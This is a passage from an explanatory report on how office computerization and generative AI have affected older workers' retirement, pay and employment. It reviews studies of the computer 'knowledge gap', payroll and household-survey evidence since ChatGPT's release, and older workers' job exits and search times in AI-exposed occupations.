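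Workers who keep their jobs can still lose pay. In American data, Kogan and Papanikolaou found that even technologies that raised total pay and employment in the affected groups lowered the earnings of people already in those jobs. The losses were mainly among older, white-collar and higher-paid workers, while new entrants earned more. The likely reason is that experienced workers are paid partly for their knowledge of the older technology.

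### Cutting hiring or cutting staff

A firm that needs fewer workers can stop replacing those who leave, or it can push out some of those it has. A hiring freeze mainly affects young people, who can usually train for something else before they have spent years in the occupation. Being pushed out does more harm, especially to workers who will struggle to find another job before they retire.

Whether automation leads to layoffs depends largely on how fast the work disappears compared with how fast workers leave on their own. A firm that has 100 employees, needs only 80, and normally loses 9 percent of its staff a year can stop hiring and have about 83 people after two years and 75 after three. It would reach 80 during the third year without dismissing anyone. Turnover among telephone operators ran as high as 40 percent a year, enough to shrink a staff of 100 to 22 in three years without new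 hiring. But operators had to staff the switchboards until the day of the changeover, when most of the work disappeared within minutes. AT&T stopped hiring most young operators afterwards, and existing operators also lost their jobs.

Workers' prospects also depend on whether their employer has other work they can do. German plants often did, while the telephone company had little to offer women besides operating. Klemm (2025), in *Early Retirement, Capital Adjustment, and Technology Adoption*, argues that experienced older workers help a firm fit new technology into its existing operations, which would give it a reason to keep them. Firms may also buy machines to fill jobs they can't find people for, which doesn't immediately threaten the workers they already have. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, found that aging populations lead to more industrial automation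 by creating a shortage of middle-aged production workers.

Protection against dismissal probably slows departures but doesn't prevent them. Nearly all the long-serving Dutch employees had permanent contracts, but their departures still rose. None of these studies tests the explanations against one another, so how much each one matters is a judgment based on comparing three quite different settings.

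If AI takes over tasks gradually, firms can adjust largely by hiring less, and reduced hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI since 2022 would fit that pattern. Older people with secure jobs would then be fairly safe, but a 58-year-old whose employer has closed would not be, because a firm that has stopped hiring 23-year-olds is unlikely to have an opening for someone near retirement.

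## Office computers and the timing of retirement

From the early 1980s, American offices replaced typewriters, paper ledgers and filing cabinets with word processors, spreadsheets and email. Managers began typing their own letters, and many secretaries became office assistants who had to know several kinds of software. This shift is probably the closest precedent for AI in white-collar work. As Pizzinelli and Tavares point out, computers changed office jobs in many industries at once, while earlier automation was concentrated in manufacturing.

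Most people were in mid-career when the change came. Nearly all Americans who retired before 2017 had finished high school before computers mattered much in the job market, so those who learned to use them had to do so at work. Many men born in the 1930s first had to learn to type.

### Obsolete skills and higher productivity

A new technology can make people retire earlier or later. For example, when a firm buys accounting software, much of what a bookkeeper has learned in 30 years of keeping paper ledgers becomes worth less to any employer. Learning the software takes effort, and she has few working years left to benefit from it, so she may decide to retire. But if she learns it, she can get more done in a day and may earn more, which gives her a reason to stay.

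Whether new technology delays or hastens retirement may depend on whether workers expected it. Bartel and Sicherman (1999) summarize their 1993 study in *Technological Change and the Labor Market*. In an industry whose methods are always changing, people may train throughout their careers, and human capital theory (which treats skills as an investment) predicts that those who train more will retire later. If change suddenly speeds up, skills lose value faster than people had planned for, and a worker near retirement has little reason to retrain.

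One study followed older American men from 1966 to 1983 and measured technological change by productivity growth in each man's industry. An earlier version, *Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers* (1990), covered 35 industrial sectors. Men in industries with faster average technological change retired later. When change in an industry unexpectedly accelerated, men there retired earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

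Productivity growth is a crude measure of technological change because it also moves with the business cycle. People who enjoy learning may choose fast-changing industries and retire late for other reasons, which would weaken the first result more than the second. The data end in 1983, just as personal computers were reaching offices.

### Computer users retired later

In *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, Friedberg (1999) found in Health and Retirement Study data that older workers who did not use a computer were 25 percent more likely to leave work between 1992 and 1996 than those who did.

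This could mean that people who planned to keep working made the effort to learn to use computers. Friedberg found some support for this. Computer use was much the same at most ages and dropped only among the oldest workers, which suggests that people avoided computers because they were about to retire rather than because of their age.

To get around the problem, Friedberg predicted each older worker's computer use from the average among prime-age workers in the same type of job. A 60-year-old's retirement plans can't affect how many 40-year-olds in similar jobs use computers, so differences in this average should come from the work itself. In a version of the paper covering departures from 1992 to 1994, this method suggested that using a computer lowered the probability of retiring by 30 percent. In the 1999 version, Friedberg called the results inconclusive, though they also suggested that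 computer users were less likely to retire, most clearly at ages 55 to 59. The published version, *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (2003), also concluded that computer users retired later and that older people used computers less because they were close to retirement.

The method works only if jobs with many computers don't delay retirement for some other reason, and such jobs are often less physically tiring and better paid. Friedberg adjusted for many features of the jobs and the workers, but probably couldn't capture all of them. Schleife (2006), reviewed in Komp-Leukkunen's *Extended Working Lives in Denmark and Finland* (2024), found that the link between computer use and employment disappeared after similar adjustments. The evidence that learning to use a computer lengthened careers is therefore suggestive at best.

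### The knowledge gap

There is stronger evidence that computers pushed out people who had not learned to use them. Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, estimated how far older workers in each occupation lagged behind between 1984 and 2017. They defined this "knowledge gap" as the probability that a computer would be useful in a person's job but the person can't use one:

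Knowledge gap = P(computer is useful) × [1 − P(worker can use it, given that it is useful)]

Surveys don't measure whether a computer would be useful, so Hudomiet and Willis assumed that workers in their forties used one whenever it would be. The gap is therefore the difference in computer use between people in their forties and people aged 50 to 69 in the same line of work. NBER's *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021) gives an example: if 70 percent of secretaries in their forties used word processors and 60 percent of those over 50 did, the gap would be 10 percentage points.

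The gap was widest among highly skilled workers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It peaked later and at a lower level among people with less education. Computer programmers never had a gap, while property managers and some sales staff still had a sizable one around 2010. The gap had largely closed by the mid-2010s.

Hudomiet and Willis then checked whether more older workers left the labor force when the gap in their occupation was wide. They first compared the same occupations over time. Their second analysis also compared older workers with people in their forties in the same occupation and year, which removes the influence of anything that affected both age groups equally, such as falling demand for clerks.

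A 10-point gap raised the share of workers aged 50 to 69 who left the labor force within a year by 1 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 8 percent. If the gap stayed at 10 points for five years, about 62 of every 100 workers would still be in the labor force, compared with 66 without the gap. The table shows the effect of a 10-point gap on different groups, with workers in their forties for comparison.

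| Group | Extra exits from the labor force per year, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.7 |
| Women | 1.8 |
| Aged 50–54 | 0.5 |
| Aged 55–59 | 1.4 |
| Aged 60–64 | 1.7 |
| Aged 65–69 | 1.0 |
| Professionals | 1.3 |
| Office and administrative staff | 2.4 |

Office staff may have had less say than professionals over whether to use a computer, and software also eliminated some of their jobs. The effect was smaller after 65, probably because many people with less attachment to their jobs had already retired.

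The gap had no clear effect on unemployment, but people in occupations with a gap were more likely to move from full-time to part-time work. Among those who worked all year, a 10-point gap lowered annual pay by about 2.5 percent in the more reliable comparison. The loss was 6 to 7 percent when Hudomiet and Willis included people who worked only part of the year.

The same pattern appears in the Health and Retirement Study. Workers in their late fifties whose occupations had a 10-point gap put their chance of working past 65 almost 7 points lower than others did. By about age 65 they had worked roughly nine months less, although that estimate is imprecise. They were no more likely than others to be depressed or to dislike their jobs.

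Friedberg found that people close to retirement don't bother to learn, so a wide gap could result from retirement plans as well as cause retirement. Retirement plans could explain the results only if something else made older workers in particular occupations plan to leave in the same years that computers arrived there. Hudomiet and Willis know of no plausible candidate, but they can't rule one out.

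### Shrinking occupations grew older

Computers also reduced the number of routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and clerical work, in which people mostly follow rules that a programmer can write down. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, expected the workforce in such occupations to age. Older workers have a reason to stay because their skills are tied to the occupation, young people have a reason to avoid it, and firms cut back on hiring.

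One study of 330 occupations between 1980 and 2005 tested whether the average age of workers rises faster in shrinking occupations. The average age of American workers rose by 3.3 years in that time. For each percentage point that an occupation lost as a share of total employment, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years. Occupations that had been heavily routine in 1980 also aged faster than others, mainly because fewer young people worked in them. An aging workforce can therefore be a sign that an occupation is in decline, even if nobody has been laid off.

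Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labor markets to find out which jobs replaced the routine ones. They sorted the non-routine jobs into a higher-paid half, mostly professional and technical, and a lower-paid half that included cleaning, care work and manual labor. Hourly pay in the lower half was about 25 percent below pay in routine jobs. The table shows the extra change per decade, in percentage points of each group's employment, in markets where the initial share of routine jobs was 10 points higher.

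| Workers | Routine jobs | Higher-paid non-routine | Lower-paid non-routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, aged 16–29 | −3.1 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| All, aged 55–64 | −2.5 | −0.6 | +3.1 |
| Some college, aged 16–29 | −1.8 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Some college, aged 55–64 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |

Education protected older workers much less than younger ones. Among people with at least a year of college, the young mostly gained better-paid jobs, while those near retirement gained lower-paid ones.

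Some older clerks probably became cleaners, but Autor and Dorn counted the jobs that people in each age group held and did not follow individuals, so we cannot tell how many from their data. If clerks retire at 60 and cleaners work until 65, lower-paid jobs will make up more of older people's employment even if nobody changes occupation. Hudomiet and Willis followed individuals for a year at a time and found no clear sign that the knowledge gap pushed them into lower-paid occupations. Early retirement may therefore explain part of the shift toward lower-paid jobs.

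*How did computerization since the 1980s affect older workers?* (Belbase and Chen, 2019) reached the more reassuring conclusion that older workers fared much like everyone else. Between 1979 and 2017, the share of workers aged 55 to 64 in routine jobs fell from 53.5 to 38.0 percent, a slightly smaller drop than among workers aged 25 to 54. Computer use in the older group rose from 49 percent in 1998 to 86 percent in 2012, almost level with the younger group. But these figures also cover only people who had jobs, so they leave out a typist who retired at 58 to avoid using a word processor. In addition, the workers aged 55 to 64 in 2017 were 17 to 26 in 1979, young enough to avoid declining occupations from the start.

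### Age when the change arrived

Following people born in the same years removes the second of these problems. Pizzinelli and Tavares did this for American men during the decline of manufacturing between 1980 and 2000. Men born from 1935 to 1944 were about 36 to 45 in 1980 and 56 to 65 in 2000. Over that time, manufacturing's share of their employment fell by more than 7 percentage points and the share in higher-paying industries fell by about 2, while the share in lower-paying industries rose by about 9.

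Men born from 1945 to 1955 fared better. The share working in manufacturing fell by only 3 percentage points, with 2 points moving to lower-paying industries and 1 to higher-paying ones. Men born from 1955 to 1964, many of whom were still in school in 1980, moved mostly from low-paying industries to high-paying ones. Automation can't fully explain these differences, because people tend to move into better-paid work as they age, later generations had more education, and imports were also reducing factory employment. Still, the men who reached their late fifties in 2000 had clearly done worst, and the shift had begun when they were in mid-career.

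Between 2000 and 2019, routine office jobs' share of employment hardly changed among men born from 1955 to 1964, who were 36 to 45 in 2000. It fell by about 2 points among men born from 1965 to 1974, and by far more among those born from 1975 to 1984, whose share in higher-paying occupations rose by 25 points. The older men mostly seem to have stayed in the same kind of work. But the figures for men are a poor guide to office work overall, because across all ages the routine office share fell by more than 7 points for women and just over 1 point for men.

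### Learning to use AI

An older office worker in 2026 is in a much better position to adapt than a typist was in 1985. Most already use computers every day, and they can give AI tools instructions in plain language without first learning a programming language or menu commands. This may make the tools easier to learn. Using them well is harder because the user still has to notice when a fluent answer is wrong, though long experience could help with that.

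Early wage data suggest that employers value experience more in AI-exposed jobs, but not at every stage of a career. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) compared the quarter of US occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, from 2018 to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an extra year of experience added about 0.26 percentage points more to pay in exposed occupations for someone three years into a career. The gain from another year was unchanged for someone with 15 years' experience and 0.12 points smaller for someone with 25. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes practical judgment more valuable and routines learned with older tools less valuable. Their estimates measure what one more year of experience adds to pay, so they don't show that experienced workers' total pay fell.

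AI tools also change much faster than office software did. The knowledge gap took about three decades to close, which gave many people time to learn and others time to retire. New AI models come out every few months, and a technique that works with one may be pointless with the next. If this is the kind of unexpected acceleration that Bartel and Sicherman studied, it should lead to earlier retirement.

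Fast change removes one disadvantage of age, the shorter time left to use a new skill. If a skill is out of date after two years, a 58-year-old and a 35-year-old both get two years of use from it. However, both must then keep learning, and the older worker can more easily decide to stop. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, suggests that some older workers may retire to avoid learning AI at all.

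Employers could offer training, but the evidence from computers is mixed. According to a study that Komp-Leukkunen reviews, training in the late 1990s raised older workers' chances of staying in work, but not by enough to offset the effect of computers in pushing them toward retirement. Komp-Leukkunen's own analysis of Danes and Finns aged 51 to 70 in 2017 found that past computer training made no difference to whether they were still working. By then, nearly everyone in those countries could use a computer. AI is at a much earlier stage. In one survey that Sanzenbacher cites, only 18 percent of American workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, well below the rate for people in their thirties and forties.

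## Employment by age in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

How much AI threatens older workers depends partly on whether they hold jobs it can do. Three published findings on this can all be right, though they seem to conflict, because they compare different people and measure different things. Sanzenbacher finds that people near retirement hold jobs just as exposed to AI as people in mid-career. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that the most exposed workers tend to be older and better paid. *Employers, Take Note* (2025), published by AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, draws on research by AARP and LinkedIn. It reports that 49 percent of workers aged 50 and over are in roles insulated from generative AI, compared with 42 percent of younger workers.

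### Who holds the exposed jobs

Sanzenbacher used an index from Tufts University that scores each occupation from 0 to 100. The score combines the share of tasks on which a large language model could save more than half the time, the share suited to other machine learning tools, and how well AI can match the human abilities the job requires. He then averaged the scores of workers at each age. Two age groups can have the same average but different mixes of jobs, since a programmer and a painter average about the same score as two workers with mid-range scores.

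In Anthropic's score, a task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and enough people already use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task by itself and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. Anthropic then averages across the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to those that take more time. Computer programmers score 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

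Anthropic describes the most exposed quarter of workers as older than workers with zero exposure. The zero-exposure group includes kitchen and bar workers, many of whom are young, so the exposed group could be older even if 58-year-olds were no more exposed than 40-year-olds. The household survey data analyzed in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) fit this explanation. People under 30 held about a third of the jobs in the quarter of occupations where AI's reach had grown least, and under a fifth in the quarter where it had grown most.

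LinkedIn sorts jobs by the skills they require, according to Roskilde University's summary of its method. A job counts as insulated if AI can replicate few of its core skills. If AI can replicate many of them, the job could be disrupted. But if the job also requires many skills that AI complements, AI is likely to assist the worker. The 49 percent therefore leaves out older people whose jobs are highly exposed but may improve. It also covers only people with LinkedIn profiles, who probably include few manual workers.

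Pizzinelli and Tavares found that older workers hold more high-complementarity jobs than younger workers with the same level of education. But younger people have more education. In 2023, 47 percent of American men aged 25 to 34 had at least an associate degree, compared with 44 percent of men aged 55 to 69. Among women, the figures were 57 and 47 percent. Because graduates hold more of the high-complementarity jobs, older workers' advantage shrinks when all older workers are compared with all younger ones.

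Those jobs also suit many older people because they pay more, allow more work from home and involve less physical effort, though they are more often stressful. However, Pizzinelli and Tavares note in *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* that a sizeable share of older workers remain in jobs with high AI exposure and low complementarity, such as telemarketing. A 60-year-old with only a high school education is much less likely than a college graduate of the same age to have a job in which AI is expected to help.

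### Payroll records through June 2026

The most detailed American figures on employment by age come from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used its records to follow firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, and in August 2026 they extended the data through June. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

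Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there would have been 110 by June 2026 if those jobs had kept pace, but there were only 89:

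Shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The table compares employment growth, in percentage points, in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for firms in the data since 2018. The second column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Gap in employment growth | Gap after adjusting for education |
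|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the gaps for the youngest group are distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted gap is only marginally so. For workers aged 50 and over, the unadjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5. This range rules out a drop as large as the one in the youngest group, but not a moderate decline.

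Headcounts also show little about what happens to individual workers, because someone who turns 50 joins the oldest group and can offset the loss of a 61-year-old whom the firm pushed out. The main sample covers only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it leaves out people whose employers closed. The results were similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, so the main sample probably doesn't miss a large loss from closures.

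Most of the adjustment came through reduced hiring, much as it did in German factories when robots spread. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not become more likely to leave their employers. Steady employment among people over 50 is therefore weak evidence of how easily a displaced older worker could find a new job.

The 19 percent figure probably doesn't apply to the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than average, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health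 care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

### Why experience might protect people

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can learn from courses, textbooks and written procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentors and meeting the same kind of problem many times. A new accountant knows the tax rules, which are also in a language model's training data. An accountant with 30 years' experience may also know which clients tend to omit information.

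To test the idea, the researchers scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score rises with the formal education a job requires and with subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score rises with required work experience and on-the-job training, and with activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for senior workers remains after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for entry-level workers does not.

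A second test used Anthropic's records of whether people have Claude do a task for them (automated use) or help them do it (assisted use). Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of automated use. For those over 50, the link with automated use was close to zero, and employment grew 1.5 points more for each standard deviation of assisted use. However, in the same analysis, employment of the over-50s grew 3.7 points less for each standard deviation of overall Claude use. With newer usage data the estimate was −5.1 points, but it was far too imprecise to support a conclusion.

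A slowdown in hiring could produce much of this age pattern even if tacit knowledge played no role, because young people need new openings to start a career. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs are more alike in how much they rely on new hires, so a general slowdown should affect them about equally. This makes a general slowdown less likely to be the full explanation for the young, but it doesn't show that older workers kept their jobs because of what they know. Seniority and the cost of dismissing people could also have protected them.

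Experience also seems to protect people less in jobs that employ few graduates. Among these jobs, the employment gap between those more and less exposed to AI extends to workers as old as 30.

### The household survey and workers over 50

Dominski and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, which includes employees of small firms. They rated how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and with agents (which can carry out a series of steps on their own). They then compared occupations whose scores rose a lot with occupations that employed similar people but whose scores rose less. The standard deviation of the increase is about 12 points out of 100, roughly the gap between the average office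 support job and the average computer job.

Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of AI exposure. The decline was concentrated among young people without a degree, and customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of it. The number of employed college graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by about 4.5 percent. Total employment did not clearly change.

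Dominski and colleagues also ran a quarterly analysis, which follows each occupation from early 2023 to mid-2026 and tests whether its employment changed as AI moved from one stage to the next. The table shows both sets of results per standard deviation of exposure. Changes in the number of workers are given as approximate percentages, and changes in unemployment are in percentage points.

| Age | Workers, three-year change | Workers, quarterly analysis | Unemployment, three-year change | Unemployment, quarterly analysis |
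|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −8.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| 30–49 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 50–64 | −0.8 | −2.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Neither employment estimate for workers aged 50 to 64 is statistically significant, so the survey broadly agrees with the payroll data. However, the quarterly analysis shows a significant rise in their unemployment, and their working week became about 20 minutes shorter. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so the rise is among people who had worked in exposed jobs. One or two of the 25 estimates in this set of results could look significant by chance, though the unemployment estimate is among the firmer ones. The three-year comparison shows no change in hours and no clear rise in unemployment for the age group as a whole.

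Over the three years, unemployment among college graduates from more exposed occupations rose by about half a percentage point in each age group, including the oldest. Graduates aged 30 to 49 also gained jobs in these occupations, which suggests more turnover, but workers aged 50 to 64 had no overall gain in jobs to offset the rise in unemployment. Sanzenbacher likewise finds that older workers in exposed jobs have become somewhat more likely to stop working since ChatGPT's release.

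Part-time work also fell by 0.8 percentage points among people aged 50 to 64 in more exposed occupations, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Many people cut their hours before they retire, so a shortage of part-time office jobs could lead some to retire sooner.

### The case against blaming AI

If AI caused the decline among young American workers, similar declines should eventually appear in other countries that use it. Dominski and colleagues note that Kauhanen and Rouvinen, Facius and Iacono, and Hernæs and Kostøl have so far found little effect on young workers in the Nordic countries, all using administrative records. Such records are less likely to be skewed by a small sample or an unusual set of firms. Nordic employers may be using AI differently, or something else may explain much of the American pattern.

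Higher interest rates are one possible explanation for the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for that sensitivity, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. It also kept widening after rates had peaked. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office hiring.

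The case for remote work as an explanation is stronger. Beginners are harder to train remotely, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and entry-level hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work. In the ADP data, most of the link remained, and it also appeared in jobs that people can't do from home. Dominski and colleagues found that adjusting for the growth of remote work since 2023 left their 8 percent decline almost unchanged, but also adjusting for how common remote work was at the start cut the decline by up to half and made it less certain.

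Frank and colleagues found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. In the ADP data, young people's employment in exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic, then fell relative to other occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that this relative decline has totaled about 30 points since the 2020 peak. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so a return to normal doesn't explain them. Dominski and colleagues found no decline among workers under 30 when they ran the same three-year comparison on periods that ended before ChatGPT's release.

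Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference in the ADP data, halving the gap for the youngest workers. This could mean graduates' jobs suffered for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they don't regard their study, or any single study, as definitive. AI probably accounts for some of the decline among young Americans, but the data can't yet show how much.

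The cause of the slump matters to older job seekers. If high interest rates caused it, it should ease as borrowing gets cheaper. If employers are avoiding beginners because remote training is difficult, experienced applicants should be in demand. But if AI is doing the work, firms may need fewer new people of any age.

### Clerical workers

Dominski and colleagues found that office and administrative jobs accounted for 42 percent of the employment decline among workers under 30, though only 13 percent of young workers held such jobs. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, customer service lost the most young workers, and secretarial and bookkeeping jobs were also among those that lost the most. With fewer young recruits, the workforce in exposed occupations is getting older, as it did in routine occupations when computers arrived.

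Older people in these jobs would often struggle to cope with a layoff. Clerical workers make up most of the 6.1 million Americans whom Manning and Aguirre classed as highly exposed to AI with a low capacity to adapt. In their index, an occupation's score for capacity to adapt is higher if its workers have savings, which give them time to look for work, and lower if its workforce is older.

Age often makes it harder to find a new job, but older people also tend to have more savings. A 60-year-old manager may have enough to live on during a long search, or to retire. A secretary of the same age has the same difficulty finding work but has probably saved much less. Office staff, the group with the least protection now, were also among the workers most likely to leave the labor force in the past when their computer skills fell behind.

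### Whether experience will keep its value

AI can do far more of most jobs than it could in 2023. By Dominski and colleagues' ratings, average exposure rose from 12 points before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The share of tasks that scored at least 50 rose from 8 percent with chatbots to 41 percent with agents. Agents mainly increased how much work AI could finish to a professional standard without a person. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google produced the ratings, which differed most on how much agents had added.

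Junior employees often handle a narrow set of well-defined tasks, while experienced ones cover a wider range, some of which still needs human judgment. A chatbot that drafts letters takes over part of a junior's job, but an agent that can also gather the documents, check the letter and follow up on the reply begins to do the coordinating that employers pay experienced people for. Agents may also make it easier to write down experienced workers' tacit knowledge. For example, if an insurance company has an agent work alongside its senior claims staff, the agent's logs could gradually record the unwritten rules they follow.

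Some of the protection doesn't depend on what AI can do, since clients and courts may still insist on a person in certain jobs. Firms that have hired few juniors since 2022 will also have fewer people to promote in ten years, which gives them a reason to keep experienced staff. But senior employees often supervise juniors, and a firm with fewer juniors needs less supervision.

Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of AI agents at work to January 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. A 58-year-old who plans to retire at 67 needs their experience to keep its value for nine years, nearly three times as long. Among workers under 30, employment fell by about 3 percent for each standard deviation of AI exposure over the three years to the end of 2025, and by about 8 percent over the three years to early 2026. Two quarters of data are too few to tell whether agents caused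 the larger decline. Among workers aged 50 to 64, neither analysis found a clear fall in employment through June 2026.

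## Older workers leaving AI-exposed jobs

Employment in an occupation can hold steady even as more of its older workers lose or leave their jobs, if others replace them. Researchers therefore have to follow individuals to see whether AI is shortening careers. Sanzenbacher did this for workers aged 55 and over in a June 2026 study at Boston College, using the Current Population Survey.

### Job exits before and after ChatGPT

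The survey interviews each household for four months in a row, stops for eight months, then interviews it for four more. Sanzenbacher took people who had a job at their fourth interview, between January 2014 and April 2025, and checked whether they were working at their eighth, a year later. Because of the pandemic, the study leaves out people whose second interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021. It also leaves out people whose year began before ChatGPT's release and ended after it.

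People in exposed jobs have long tended to keep working to a later age, so a direct comparison with other workers would be misleading. Over the whole period, 11.7 percent of workers in the more exposed half of the sample had stopped working a year later, compared with 14.1 percent in the less exposed half. The more exposed half also earned much more ($1,410 a week, against $869) and were almost twice as likely to have a bachelor's degree. To allow for this, the model includes each person's exposure score twice:

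Chance of stopping work = f(exposure score, exposure score if first observed after ChatGPT's release, personal and job characteristics)

The score on its own captures the long-standing difference between, say, web developers and house painters, while the score that applies only after the release captures any change in that difference. This is a form of difference-in-differences in which jobs are affected to different degrees, and it assumes that the difference would have stayed the same without AI.

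Exposure scores average 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 18. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome differed by when exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| Situation a year later | Difference before ChatGPT | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Not working | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Out of the labor force | −0.54 | +0.28 |
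| Retired, by the person's own description | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Older workers in AI-exposed jobs used to be less likely to stop working than similar people in other jobs, but that difference has nearly disappeared since ChatGPT's release. The increases in not working and in unemployment are statistically significant. The increase in leaving the labor force is as large as the increase in unemployment but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the share who called themselves retired hardly changed.

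Hudomiet and Willis found that computers, by contrast, had pushed older workers out of the labor force without clearly raising their unemployment. With AI, higher unemployment without more retirement suggests that people are losing exposed jobs and looking for new ones, not leaving to avoid AI. But a year is a short time to follow someone, and a 61-year-old who is still applying for jobs may give up by 63.

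### The predicted effect on a programmer

Sanzenbacher used these estimates to predict the share of older workers in six occupations who would stop working within a year, before and after ChatGPT's release. The predictions use the typical characteristics of people in each job and hold economic conditions constant.

| Occupation | Before | After | Extra exits per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 2 |
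| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 6 |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 11 |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 17 |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 22 |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 24 |

For programmers, the relative increase is:

(11.1 − 8.7) ÷ 8.7 = 28 percent

If these yearly rates continued for five years and nobody who stopped working returned, 56 of every 100 older programmers would still be working, compared with 63 at the earlier rate. Older programmers would still be leaving work less often than painters.

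These are predictions from a single pattern across all occupations, not counts of programmers who left. Programmers have the largest predicted increase in the table because their exposure score is 97, and the model would predict an increase for them even if their own exits had not risen. AARP wrote that older workers in jobs such as programming had become as much as 25 percent more likely to "leave the workforce", and described these people as quitting or retiring. But that figure covers everyone who stopped working, including people looking for another job, and the study's survey data don't separate people who quit from people whose employers let them go.

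Sanzenbacher counts a result as significant if it passes the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. Even if exposure made no difference, about one test in ten would pass by chance. The study also doesn't prove that AI caused the change, because anything else that hit exposed jobs harder after 2022 would look the same in the model. Sanzenbacher mentions cuts in federal research spending as a possible example. On the other hand, the boom in AI start-ups may have created jobs for data scientists and so hidden some of the damage. The survey also samples addresses and does not follow people who move, who probably include some who retired to another state.

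The rise in stock prices is a less convincing explanation. Well-paid people in exposed jobs probably own more shares than painters do, so a strong market could have let more of them stop working. But people who can afford to stop would mostly call themselves retired, and the increase was in unemployment.

### Longer searches after exposed jobs

People who lose AI-exposed jobs also seem to take longer to find new ones. Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, compared people displaced from these jobs since 2025 with other displaced workers. Those from exposed jobs took about a month longer to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

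Workers aged 35 and over who lost AI-exposed jobs took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers their age to return to full-time work. For those under 35, the difference was about three weeks. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to need a second job alongside the new one.

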